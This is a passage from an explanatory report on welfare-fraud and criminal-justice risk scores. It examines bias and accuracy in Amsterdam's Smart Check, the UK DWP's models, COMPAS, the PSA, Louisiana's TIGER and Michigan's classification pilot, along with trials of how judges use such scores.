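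Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group that the model wrongly flagged (the second row of the table), because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That aim is reasonable, but it does not give equal protection to applicants with nothing wrong in their files. The table implies that about 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants and 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants had such files. If the model wrongly flagged 150 of every 1,000 applicants in each group, it would meet the city's test, but the chance of an innocent applicant being flagged would be 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch applicants.

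The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Amsterdam was unusual in testing for bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and the French agency that pays family benefits confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

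#### Reweighting the data

To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose 40 of 100 applications from people with a Western nationality had a problem, compared with 60 of 100 from people with a non-Western nationality. The developers would count each problem case as 1.25 cases in the first group and 0.83 in the second, and adjust the applications without problems in the opposite direction. Both groups would then have a weighted problem rate of 50%, making substitutes for nationality, such as the number of addresses, less useful to the model for prediction.

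In tests, reweighting made the share of wrong flags almost equal for Western and non-Western nationals, and the model seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and reweighting widened that gap.

Amsterdam's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients, did not. The council's comments led the developers to use fewer inputs and to drop age, and on its Open Research Amsterdam website the city thanks the council for "valuable input". But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment should stop, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that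 a model with equal results for migrants overall could still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in particular neighbourhoods.

#### The live pilot

In a 2023 pilot, the city used the corrected model to score nearly 1,600 real applications. The pilot ran from April to July according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the system in the Algorithm Register, but from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. An enforcement officer first checked whether a flagged application deserved an investigation, a second officer investigated it, and someone in another department made the final decision.

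Smart Check flagged more people than the caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer. It was also hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had reversed, too, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than foreigners.

The excess of flags was probably due to a threshold that Lighthouse Reports concluded was too low, because the training data contained a far higher share of problem cases than real life does. If half of the training cases and 7% of real applications deserved investigation, and nothing else differed, then by Bayes' rule an application scored at 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of deserving investigation. The city would have been investigating people who were very probably entitled to their money, and a higher threshold could have prevented this.

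The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. The 22% is a relative difference, so its reliability depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged. Suppose the model scored 800 men and 800 women and treated both sexes alike. A gap this large would still appear by chance about one time in six if the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, but only about one time in 200 if it wrongly flagged 30%.

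The claim that Smart Check was no better than caseworkers also has a weakness. Pulitzer Center's article describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. The claim may therefore rest on caseworkers' earlier performance with different applicants.

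#### The decision to stop

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted another 12 months to refine the model, but accepted that the city could not rule out discrimination by the model.

Dropping the model was the right decision even without the bias, because the model led to more investigations and found problems at about the same rate. But Amsterdam then went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate, although it had just measured their bias against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, described this as "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

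After an update in September 2025, the public entry for Smart Check still listed the system's supposed advantages, including that it could judge applications better than staff. The entry lists the system as "out of use" but omits that the pilot had contradicted this claim.

### Britain's model for advance payments

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has kept its Universal Credit advances model in use despite finding disparities of its own. The model scores almost a million requests a year, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*. The Department for Work and Pensions published its fairness assessment for 2024–25 in July 2025. For each group it calculated how often the model referred people to an official, and how often the official then refused the advance, which DWP counts as a correct referral. It expressed both as a ratio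 to a comparison group:

| Group | Compared with | Referred by the model | Referral proved correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

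People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but this figure is unreliable because the older group made up only 0.1% of the data.

DWP's main defence is that fraudsters lie about who they are. If a gang invents claimants aged 60, a good model will flag more claims from 60-year-olds, and real people of that age will face more checks even though they are no less honest than others. This could explain a high referral rate, but the referrals should then prove correct at least as often as those for other groups. For people aged 55 to 65, they proved correct little more than half as often. DWP accepts that for older claimants the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" and has promised to retrain it.

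The defence is stronger for non-UK nationals, whose referrals were correct about as often as those of UK nationals, so the model may be finding real fraud among their claims. But an honest non-UK claimant was still more than twice as likely as an honest UK claimant to have a request held for checking. Amsterdam had also found that flags can be equally accurate for two groups without burdening them equally.

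DWP calls the results for couples and for people reporting an illness "good" because both ratios are below 1. This test is weak because it checks only whether both ratios fall on the same side of 1. The model referred couples 83% as often as single claimants, but those referrals were correct only a quarter as often. Multiplied together, these ratios show that officials confirmed fraud in couples' requests at about a fifth of the rate for single claimants. A well-targeted model would probably have referred far fewer couples.

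Nobody can tell from these ratios how many referrals were wrong. DWP reports that the model is 2.9 times as good at finding fraud as a random sample. If 1% of the claims in that sample are fraudulent, 97% of the claimants the model refers are honest, but if 20% are fraudulent, so are most of the model's referrals. Officials also decide which referrals count as correct, so when an official wrongly refuses a claim, the referral counts as a success for the model.

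DWP did not test for differences by race, sex or disability. Fewer than 70% of the people the model referred had answered the optional questions about these characteristics, and DWP considers response rates below that too unreliable. This concern is fair, since people who skip the questions may differ from those who answer. But Amnesty International told Parliament that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". DWP could survey a random sample of referred claimants instead of waiting for more of them to answer the optional questions.

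#### How much money the model saves

DWP introduced the model after a serious fraud problem. In the first 18 months of online applications for advances, it suspected 100,000 fraudulent claims worth between £98 million and £147 million (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). Its estimate of annual losses fell to between £20 million and £85 million by 2021–22, and to between zero and £60 million by 2024–25.

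The model's direct savings were small. DWP's permanent secretary told Parliament that it had saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that officials refused after a referral. That is at most about £700 per refusal. DWP has not disclosed what the model costs, and did not answer when asked whether the savings had covered its cost.

The direct figure of £5 million probably understates the model's benefit. Fraudsters who expect checks may never apply, and the model is one of a set of controls that let DWP stop requiring a face-to-face appointment before every advance. But DWP would need to show how much of this benefit comes from the model and how much from the other controls. The £5 million is weak evidence for DWP's claim that the model helped to more than halve the problem.

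### Selecting claims for a full review

In 2026 DWP confirmed that it was also testing a machine-learning model to select claims for Targeted Case Reviews, its programme for re-examining existing Universal Credit claims. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, DWP says staff will still make every decision and that some selection criteria must stay confidential.

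These reviews matter much more to the public finances than the advances model does, and they affect far more people over a longer period. DWP says they have already saved £1.7 billion, and more than two million claimants are due for review by the end of the decade. One man told Big Brother Watch that officials' demands for evidence put him under serious "psychological strain", made worse because nobody told him why he had been chosen.

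The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says only 21% of reviews find a payment error. At that rate, two million reviews would find about 420,000 errors, and nearly 1.6 million people would be reviewed even though their payments were correct.

The low success rate of reviews is the best argument for using a model. If better selection doubled the rate to 42%, DWP could find the same 420,000 errors with one million reviews, and about a million fewer people would have to prove that their payments were right. DWP could instead use the model to find more errors while reviewing just as many people. DWP has publicly emphasised prioritising cases, which is consistent with either use.

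The Lab also warns that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants. The published figures for the advances model support this for age and nationality but not for disability, judging by reported illness. People who reported an illness were much less likely to be referred than others. The warning may still apply to DWP's other pilot tools, several of which showed disparities, according to Big Brother Watch. Results from a model that scores requests for an advance are a poor guide to the results of one that selects people already receiving benefit.

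### Denmark's search for unusual households

Some pension and childcare payments in Denmark are higher for single people, so the authorities use an algorithm named Really Single to predict whether a claimant secretly has a partner. One of its inputs is an "unusual" or "atypical" living pattern, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

Investigators can check a person's current living arrangements, which they can't do with future offending. But this means looking into a claimant's private life, and one person under investigation told Amnesty International that it was like "sitting at the end of the gun". A living arrangement may also be unusual for many innocent reasons. A divorced father might rent a room in his former wife's house to be near his children, and three generations of an immigrant family might share a flat. A model that treats departures from the typical household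 as suspicious will tend to select people whose families differ from the majority's, even if it has no data on ethnicity.

### Compared with what?

Agencies have a good argument that risk models let them find the same number of frauds while investigating fewer honest people. Suppose 2% of all claims are fraudulent, but 6% of the claims a model selects are. To find 60 frauds, an agency would need to check 3,000 claims at random, which would mean investigating 2,940 honest people. With the model, it would need to check 1,000 claims and investigate 940 honest people.

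A model that makes fewer checks can disturb fewer honest people than random selection would, even in a group it selects too often. If older people made up 10% of claimants and the model referred them 2.8 times as often as everyone else, they would receive about 237 of its 1,000 checks. Under random selection, they would receive 300 of the 3,000 checks.

That result depends on the agency doing fewer checks. If it used all its staff to carry out 1,000 checks, random selection would lead it to investigate about 98 honest older people, compared with more than 220 under the model. The agency would find three times as much fraud, but older claimants would bear much of the burden. In Amsterdam, the number of investigations rose despite the city's promise to reduce them. A commitment to reduce checks therefore needs a number that others can verify, such as a yearly limit on reviews of people whose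 claims turn out to be correct.

Amsterdam's own tests showed that leaving the choice to caseworkers does not avoid bias. Human bias can be just as large and usually goes unmeasured. Random selection is fairer between groups and produces data that past suspicion has not distorted, but it wastes more of claimants' and caseworkers' time. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), an expert commission's advice on Rotterdam's model, recommends combining profiling with random samples. An agency that does this can see whether its model still does better than random selection and for whom it makes mistakes, although some honest people will be investigated only because they were picked at random.

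For most claimants, the harm depends more on the check than on how the agency selected them. An unannounced home visit is a serious burden even if the model flagged the claimant correctly. De Zwart suggested that Amsterdam could have built a model to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. That model would also have made mistakes, but the people it wrongly selected would only have received an unnecessary letter.

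## How accurate and how fair are the risk scores used in criminal courts?

A judge deciding on bail cannot check what a defendant will do in the way a welfare agency can check a doubtful claim by asking for a payslip. She has to rely on how similar people behaved, whether she knows this from a risk score or from her own experience.

### How the Public Safety Assessment works

The PSA gives separate results for three outcomes, and their definitions are easy to misread. APPR, which publishes the tool, counts a failure to appear only if a defendant misses a hearing and the court responds with a warrant or something similar. But it counts a citation or summons as a new arrest, so a defendant who gets a summons for shoplifting counts the same as one taken to jail for burglary.

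The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) explains that each fact earns points according to how strongly it relates to the outcome. Race, ethnicity and geography earn none. For failure to appear, a pending charge, any earlier conviction and a missed hearing more than two years ago add one point each. One missed hearing in the past two years adds two points, and two or more add four. The total then becomes a score:

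| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Luis, an invented defendant, has a pending charge, an earlier conviction and one recent missed hearing, which give him four points and a score of 4. Without the conviction, he would have three points and the same score. With the conviction and a second recent missed hearing, he would have six points and a score of 5. His score is the same whether he missed a hearing because he ran away or because he was in hospital.

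APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids courts to combine the three results into one. A combined score would hide the difference between a forgetful defendant, who may only need a text message reminder, and a dangerous one. Staff may not calculate scores by hand, because people make mistakes, and each report must list the defendant's results for all nine factors. A defence lawyer who sees that the report has counted someone else's conviction can therefore work out the correct score.

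The local release matrix then turns the scores into a recommendation. Some courts also explain what a score means in practice. A leaflet from Fresno County, California, for example, prints success rates of 89% and 85% beside its example scores. These rates are more useful to a judge than a score of 1 or 2 alone, provided they come from local cases.

### What is known about COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) belongs to Equivant, a company formerly named Northpointe. The version that ProPublica published in 2016 had 137 questions. Staff answered some from criminal records and asked the defendant others, including whether his parents had been to prison and how many of his friends took illegal drugs. Only some of the answers appear to count toward the reoffending scores.

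Each COMPAS score runs from 1 to 10 and ranks the defendant against a comparison group. A score of 8 means he ranks above about 70% of that group, not that he has an 80% chance of reoffending. Equivant usually classes scores of 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. It keeps the exact weights secret, so a defendant can check his answers but, unlike Luis, cannot recalculate the score.

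COMPAS also uses gender, which a Wisconsin defendant challenged as discrimination. According to Chohlas-Wood, a Stanford researcher writing for the Brookings Institution, the court accepted the use of gender because it made the scores more accurate. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a tool that ignores gender can overestimate women's risk. Leaving out a sensitive fact does not always make a score fairer, although a man might reasonably object to getting a higher score for something he cannot change.

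### How well the scores predict

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report the results of several reviews, which mostly measure how well a tool ranks people (AUC):

| Tools | Studies | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS | 2021 review | 0.64 to 0.73 |
| Nine sentencing tools | 2022 review, all studies | 0.42 to 0.82 |
| The same sentencing tools | Only studies of more than 500 people | 0.57 to 0.75 |
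| Nine tools in 13 countries | 2012 review of 68 studies | Averages of 0.66 for any offence, 0.72 for violence and 0.74 for sexual offences |

An AUC of 0.42 is worse than guessing, and 0.82 would be impressive for a court tool. Neither extreme appears in the larger studies, so both may partly reflect chance in small samples. Because violent and sexual offences are rare, the higher average AUCs for them do not mean that a "high risk" label is correct more often.

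Few studies test calibration. A2J Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) partly tests it, using arrests from 2016 to early 2020. The rate of new arrests rose by a broadly similar amount with each step up the scale, with possible small departures in the middle. There was weak evidence that the rate of missed hearings rose unevenly. If the steps are uneven, a matrix that tightens conditions at every step would be too strict at some steps and too lenient at others, even if the tool ranked everyone well.

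California law defines validation as measuring both a tool's accuracy and any disparate effect by gender, race or ethnicity (Sacramento County Probation, 2022). In most places, though, there is too little evidence to say which tool predicts best or whether it would predict as well in another county. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trust studies of missed hearings more than studies of rearrest, because arrests also reflect policing.

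### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 ProPublica examined the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether they were charged with new crimes over the next two years. Among those who were not charged, 45% of black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who were charged, 28% of black defendants had received a low score, compared with 48% of white defendants. ProPublica concluded from these differences that the tool was biased.

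The developer replied that a score meant about the same for black and white defendants. Among those with medium or high scores, about 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. On this measure, a judge who treated the two groups' scores alike would not overestimate black defendants' risk of reoffending.

Both sets of figures came from the same data, and they do not contradict each other. An invented example shows why. Groups A and B each contain 1,000 defendants, and 50% of group A and 30% of group B will reoffend. In each group, the tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags will reoffend.

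| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Chance of a flag for someone who will not reoffend | 40% | 17% |

The developer and a critic of this tool could both be right if the developer said that its flags are equally reliable for both groups and the critic said that people in group A who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in the other group. Group A has more correct flags, so at the same precision it also has more wrong ones, and these fall on a smaller number of non-reoffenders.

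Chouldechova set out the relationship in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). In the terms used here, it is:

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × share of reoffenders flagged

For group A, this gives a false positive rate of 1 × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 0.6 = 0.40. For group B, the first term falls to 0.3 ÷ 0.7, so the rate is 0.17. If base rates differ between groups, a tool that has the same precision and flags the same share of reoffenders in each group must have unequal false positive rates, unless its flags are never wrong.

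Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Unless two groups reoffend at the same rate or prediction is perfect, a score cannot meet three conditions at once: calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. Better software can shrink the gaps in average scores, but no court tool comes close to perfect prediction.

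Chohlas-Wood says ProPublica's analysis has a substantial statistical flaw, because different offence rates can produce a gap in false positive rates without a biased model. Such a gap is indeed not proof of a faulty model. However, the extra wrong flags are no less harmful to the people who receive them, and the arithmetic does not explain why the recorded offence rates differ.

Criminal records can differ between racial groups more than behaviour does. Chohlas-Wood notes that black and white Americans use marijuana at roughly equal rates, but courts have convicted black Americans of possession more often. Convictions for violent crime appear to follow actual rates of victimisation more closely, so a score that predicts violence may be less distorted in this respect.

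### Which kind of fairness matters?

A judge needs risk scores to be calibrated within each group, so that the same score means the same chance of reoffending for everyone. If "high risk" meant a 60% chance for defendants of one race and a 40% chance for those of another, a judge who treated them alike would be too harsh on one group or too lenient on the other.

The false positive rate is a better measure of whom detention harms. Although the flags in the invented example are equally reliable for both groups, a court that jailed everyone flagged would jail 200 people in group A who would not have reoffended, and 120 in group B. Their families would lose wages and perhaps a home.

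When courts use risk scores to offer help such as drug treatment or job training, the more important error is missing someone who needs it. If Broward County had used COMPAS only to offer such help to people with medium or high scores, 48% of the white defendants who reoffended would have received no offer.

The false positive rates can be equalised, but doing so leaves someone worse off. If group A's rate were lowered to 17% at the same precision, the tool would correctly flag only about 26% of the group's future reoffenders instead of 60%. The court could instead raise group B's rate to 40%, but that would wrongly flag another 160 people without helping anyone in group A.

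The false positive rate can also improve for a bad reason, such as more arrests for trivial offences. Suppose the police arrest 500 more people in group A for such offences, and none of them are flagged or reoffend. The group now has 1,000 non-reoffenders instead of 500, so its false positive rate falls from 40% to 20%. A court that watched only this rate would record the change as progress, even though the same 200 people are still wrongly flagged.

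Studies of court tools mostly examine whether a score predicts equally well across groups. One review of 11 studies found generally similar results across racial and ethnic groups, although three of the studies found weaker prediction for defendants of colour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the review might have reached a different conclusion if it had compared error rates. Tools that leave out race can still produce racial disparities, because they usually include age, and black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white defendants.

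### Do the scores predict better than judges?

Judges differ widely in the share of defendants they release. In one American jurisdiction, some released about 50% and others almost 90%, according to Chohlas-Wood. Researchers studying that jurisdiction simulated a checklist that used only age and the number of earlier missed hearings. They estimated that following it would have cut detention by 30% without increasing misconduct.

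The best-known comparison, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), used past bail cases from New York City. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on these cases and estimated that it could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no more crime. "Crime" here mainly means missing a court date, so the first figure is not an estimate of how many robberies or assaults the model would prevent.

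The researchers used differences in leniency between judges to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The model picks out the ten defendants with the highest predicted risk from the lenient judge's 90. The lenient judge released the remaining 80 too, so the researchers know what they did and can compare their record with that of the strict judge's 80.

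This method works only if the two judges see similar defendants. The researchers tried several assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. They chose bail partly because the law limited judges to weighing the risk of flight or rearrest. At sentencing, a judge may also want to punish or deter, so a decision that looks like a poor forecast may reflect those aims instead.

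The simulation does provide convincing evidence of a weakness in judges' decisions. Strict judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just the next-riskiest defendants. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people who faced minor charges and holding low-risk people who faced serious ones. A model that only imitated the judges' usual decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did, which suggests that part of their error is inconsistency.

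The New York results are weaker evidence for the tools that courts use, because the model used a more complex method than the PSA and the simulation assumed that it would replace judges, not advise them. In a later analysis of the same data, Rambachan made fewer assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic prediction errors. Replacing those judges' decisions where they made such errors improved the results, but the effect of replacing all their decisions depended on how one weighed jail against misconduct.

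Laboratory studies avoid the missing outcomes by asking people to predict cases that have already ended. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid gave people recruited online a short description of each defendant. These people, who had no training in criminal justice, predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. So did a simple formula based on age and number of earlier convictions.

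The participants learned after each prediction whether they had been right, which may have taught them what to look for. Judges don't get this immediate feedback, because months can pass before a defendant reoffends and they may never hear of it. In later studies without immediate feedback, people's predictions were considerably worse. The descriptions also contained only relevant facts, whereas judges have to pick these out from police reports, lawyers' arguments and their own impressions of the defendant. The study is therefore stronger evidence that COMPAS adds little to a formula that uses only two facts than that untrained people predict as well as COMPAS in real conditions.

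Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that judges in one randomised trial made fewer errors than they would have by following the PSA's recommendations alone. The judges could choose between release on a signature, a small cash bail and a large one. Following the PSA alone would have produced more false positives in particular, demanding cash from more people who would not have reoffended.

This does not necessarily contradict the New York result, because the two studies tested different tools and decisions. Part of the harshness may also come from the local matrix. If so, the court could make its recommendations milder without changing the tool's weights.

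### Parole in Louisiana

Louisiana now bars prisoners from parole if their TIGER score is moderate or high. Researchers at Louisiana State University built the tool from 15 years of records on more than 100,000 released prisoners, according to LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021). The university claims the tool is at least 80% accurate, compared with 62% for the 13-question tool the state used before.

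At the time, about 42% of released prisoners returned to prison within five years, so predicting that nobody would return would have been right about 58% of the time. The old tool was hardly better, and 80% would be a real improvement. But 80% accuracy still means 200 mistakes among 1,000 prisoners. If half of them were false positives, the law would bar 100 of the 580 people who would not have returned, or about one in six. The true split could be better or worse, and it can't be worked out from the overall accuracy.

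TIGER's creators wanted to find out which prisoners needed counselling, treatment or job training. A threshold that made sense for offering such help may be far too low for refusing a hearing.

Most of the inputs describe a prisoner's past, such as his age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole violations. None of the inputs covers what he has done in prison to reform. ProPublica describes Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and kept a clean disciplinary record, but the state cancelled his hearing because his score was moderate. Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar record when the board released him in 2021, after a warden praised his efforts. Nearly four years later, he had not violated his parole. One success cannot prove a moderate rating wrong, but the old system did allow the board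 to consider the warden's opinion.

Parole has since become much rarer. ProPublica counted 185 releases in the first two years under Governor Jeff Landry, compared with 858 in the two years before. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714. If the board had kept granting parole at its old rate, those 714 hearings would have led to about 343 releases, so stricter votes account for part of the fall in releases.

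The score is only one cause of the drop in hearings. The same law also requires three years of good conduct instead of one, and an earlier reform had already released many of the people who were easiest to parole. The clearest figure for the score's own effect is at least 70 hearings cancelled between August and mid-December 2024.

The tool had a different reputation when the parole board could weigh it with other evidence. LSU describes prisoners whom the board released partly because of their low scores, and credits TIGER with helping to cut the prison population by almost a quarter between 2017 and 2021. The 2017 sentencing reforms also contributed to that fall. Still, the contrast suggests that a change in the law can matter more to prisoners than the accuracy of the score.

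### Security levels in Michigan

Prisons also use scores to decide where to house people. These tools get less attention than court scores and sometimes less testing. In New Mexico, for example, officials used two classification tools that nobody had validated since their introduction in 2003, according to the *New Mexico Corrections Department NMCD External Classification Validation Study*.

Michigan plans to start testing a new prisoner classification system at some of its men's prisons on 1 December 2026. Recidiviz, a nonprofit technology organisation, helped to develop it. The state expects the system to predict future violence about 30% more accurately, according to its announcement, reprinted in *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC* (Mathews, 2026). Michigan has four general security levels, and a prisoner's level affects how freely he can move, how closely staff watch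 him and which activities he can join. Prisoners at lower levels may have better access to job training and higher education.

Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, notes that the state has not explained how it calculated the 30%. The figure could mean 30% fewer errors, or it could refer to the AUC. If the AUC was previously 0.60, for example, a 30% increase would raise it to 0.78, which would be excellent, but a 30% increase in the margin over guessing would raise it only to 0.63. Michigan has also not disclosed the tool's inputs, whether staff can override a level, or how it will check for bias. The announcement does not describe the tool as AI, although Recidiviz uses AI in its wider platform.

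The new system will use current data instead of waiting for scheduled reviews. This could correct one of TIGER's faults, because a prisoner who behaves well might move to a lower level sooner. But if staff wrongly accuse him of an assault, his level might also rise before he can dispute the report.

The pilot will be hard to judge by counting assaults. If the system moves a man to a stricter level and he attacks nobody, the extra supervision may have prevented an assault, or he may never have been dangerous. Michigan could learn more by calculating the old and new scores for the same prisoners before it moves anyone, then comparing how well each score predicted violence among those whose level stayed the same. This would still leave out the prisoners whom the new system treats most differently.

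## What do judges and caseworkers do when they see a score?

Even a score that predicts well improves a decision only if the person reading it uses it sensibly. Suppose a caseworker reads a file and estimates a 20% chance of fraud, then sees a score of 60% on her screen. She might ignore the score and stay at 20%. She might adopt the 60% without looking further, which is automation bias if the file contains good evidence that the score is too high. She might also treat the score as an anchor, a starting point that pulls her own estimate towards it, and settle on 35%.

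She could also believe the 60% when it concerns a claimant she already distrusted and dismiss the same figure for one she liked. Researchers call this selective adherence. It can lead to biased decisions even when the scores are unbiased, because her prejudice determines which scores she follows.

An observer can rarely tell whether a score changed a decision or was only cited to support it. At a bail hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a prosecutor wanted a $300 cash bond from a man with three pending misdemeanour cases, while the defence asked for his release on a signature. The court official called it "a close call" and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", according to PBS Wisconsin. The score may have decided the outcome, or he may have preferred release anyway. To find out how much scores affect decisions, researchers have to compare similar cases decided with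 and without them.

### The field trial in Dane County

Dane County ran such a comparison from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered each case as it arrived, and the judge received a printout only if the last digit was even. The printout showed the three PSA scores, a recommendation from the local release matrix, and the defendant's age and criminal history. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) explains that prosecutors could not manipulate the numbers because only the clerk knew them in advance.

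In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or earlier offences. The trial therefore tested what the printout added to a fairly full file.

The main published analyses cover the first cases of 1,891 people. In a table in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70% of cases where the judge had not seen it and 75.5% of cases where the judge had. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review reports that judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but that figure alone does not show considerable influence, because decisions matched the recommendations just as often when the judge had not seen them.

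The increase of 5.6 percentage points is the better measure of influence. Allowing for chance, the true increase was probably between 2 and 10 points. Much of the remaining agreement is weak evidence of influence, because release on a signature was both the judge's usual decision and the PSA's usual recommendation. If the decisions had been independent of the recommendations, with the same overall rates, the two would still have agreed about 57% of the time.

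The same table shows where the decisions changed:

| PSA recommendation | Judge required cash bail without seeing it | Judge required cash bail after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| All cases | 25% | 26% |

With the printout, the judge imposed cash bail more often when it was recommended and less often when it was not, so its overall use hardly changed. The judge still rejected almost half of the recommendations for cash bail. The score seems to have had a modest influence, with little sign of automation bias.

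#### Did the decisions get better?

Ben-Michael and colleagues count it as an error when a judge gives a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a new offence, or imposes cash bail on someone who would have done neither without it. Only the first error is visible in the records, because no one can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved without it. This is known as the selective labels problem.

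Random assignment gets round this problem because the two groups should contain the same share of defendants who would behave well on a signature bond. If seeing the scores leads the judge to give signature bonds to one more of these people in every 100 cases, the judge must be demanding cash from one fewer of them. The researchers can therefore measure the change in unnecessary cash bail without knowing how common it was.

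The figures that Imai and colleagues published for new criminal activity show how this works:

| Outcome, as a share of all defendants in the group | Without scores | With scores |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then new criminal activity | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, no new criminal activity | 52.4% | 53.1% |

The first row suggests about 1.1 fewer wrong releases per 100 cases, and the second about 0.7 fewer unnecessary demands for cash. Together that is fewer than two errors avoided per 100 cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a more refined estimate, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in errors for missed hearings, new crime or new violent crime. The result was the same for men and women and for white and non-white defendants.

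#### What the trial could have missed

The trial's finding of "no significant change" does not rule out a small effect. A simple comparison of errors in two groups of this size has a margin of roughly seven percentage points either way. Adjusting for the defendants' records can narrow the margin, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their estimates as relatively precise. The trial could still have missed an improvement of a few errors per 100 cases, which would matter in a court that hears thousands.

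The published analyses also used interim data from about 40% of the cases in the trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final report. The scores again changed decisions modestly. Among defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 45% received a signature bond when the scores were available, compared with 58% when they were not. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

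These changes had no detectable effect on new offences, missed hearings, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. New offences occurred in 28% of cases with scores and 27% without. Danser and colleagues offer two best guesses about why. First, the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County, since people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. Second, they estimate that bail changes the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants.

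If the second estimate is right, almost no trial could have found an effect on crime. Suppose the scores change 5.6 decisions in every 100, and 5% of those changes affect whether the defendant reoffends. Even if all of that 5% prevented reoffending, there would be only about three fewer reoffenders per 1,000 defendants. Researchers would need several hundred thousand cases in each group to detect that difference reliably.

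The study is also limited to one county and to the bail decision itself, not conditions such as drug testing. A judge who sees the scores in half of all cases may learn what tends to raise them and apply this to the other half, which would make the scores seem less influential than they are. The researchers tried to reduce this problem by studying only each defendant's first case.

Imai and colleagues also found tentative signs that the scores made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men. In their data, 84% of women received a signature bond when the judge saw the scores, compared with 79% when the judge did not. With only about 200 women in each group, that gap may well be due to chance.

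### Kentucky and Virginia

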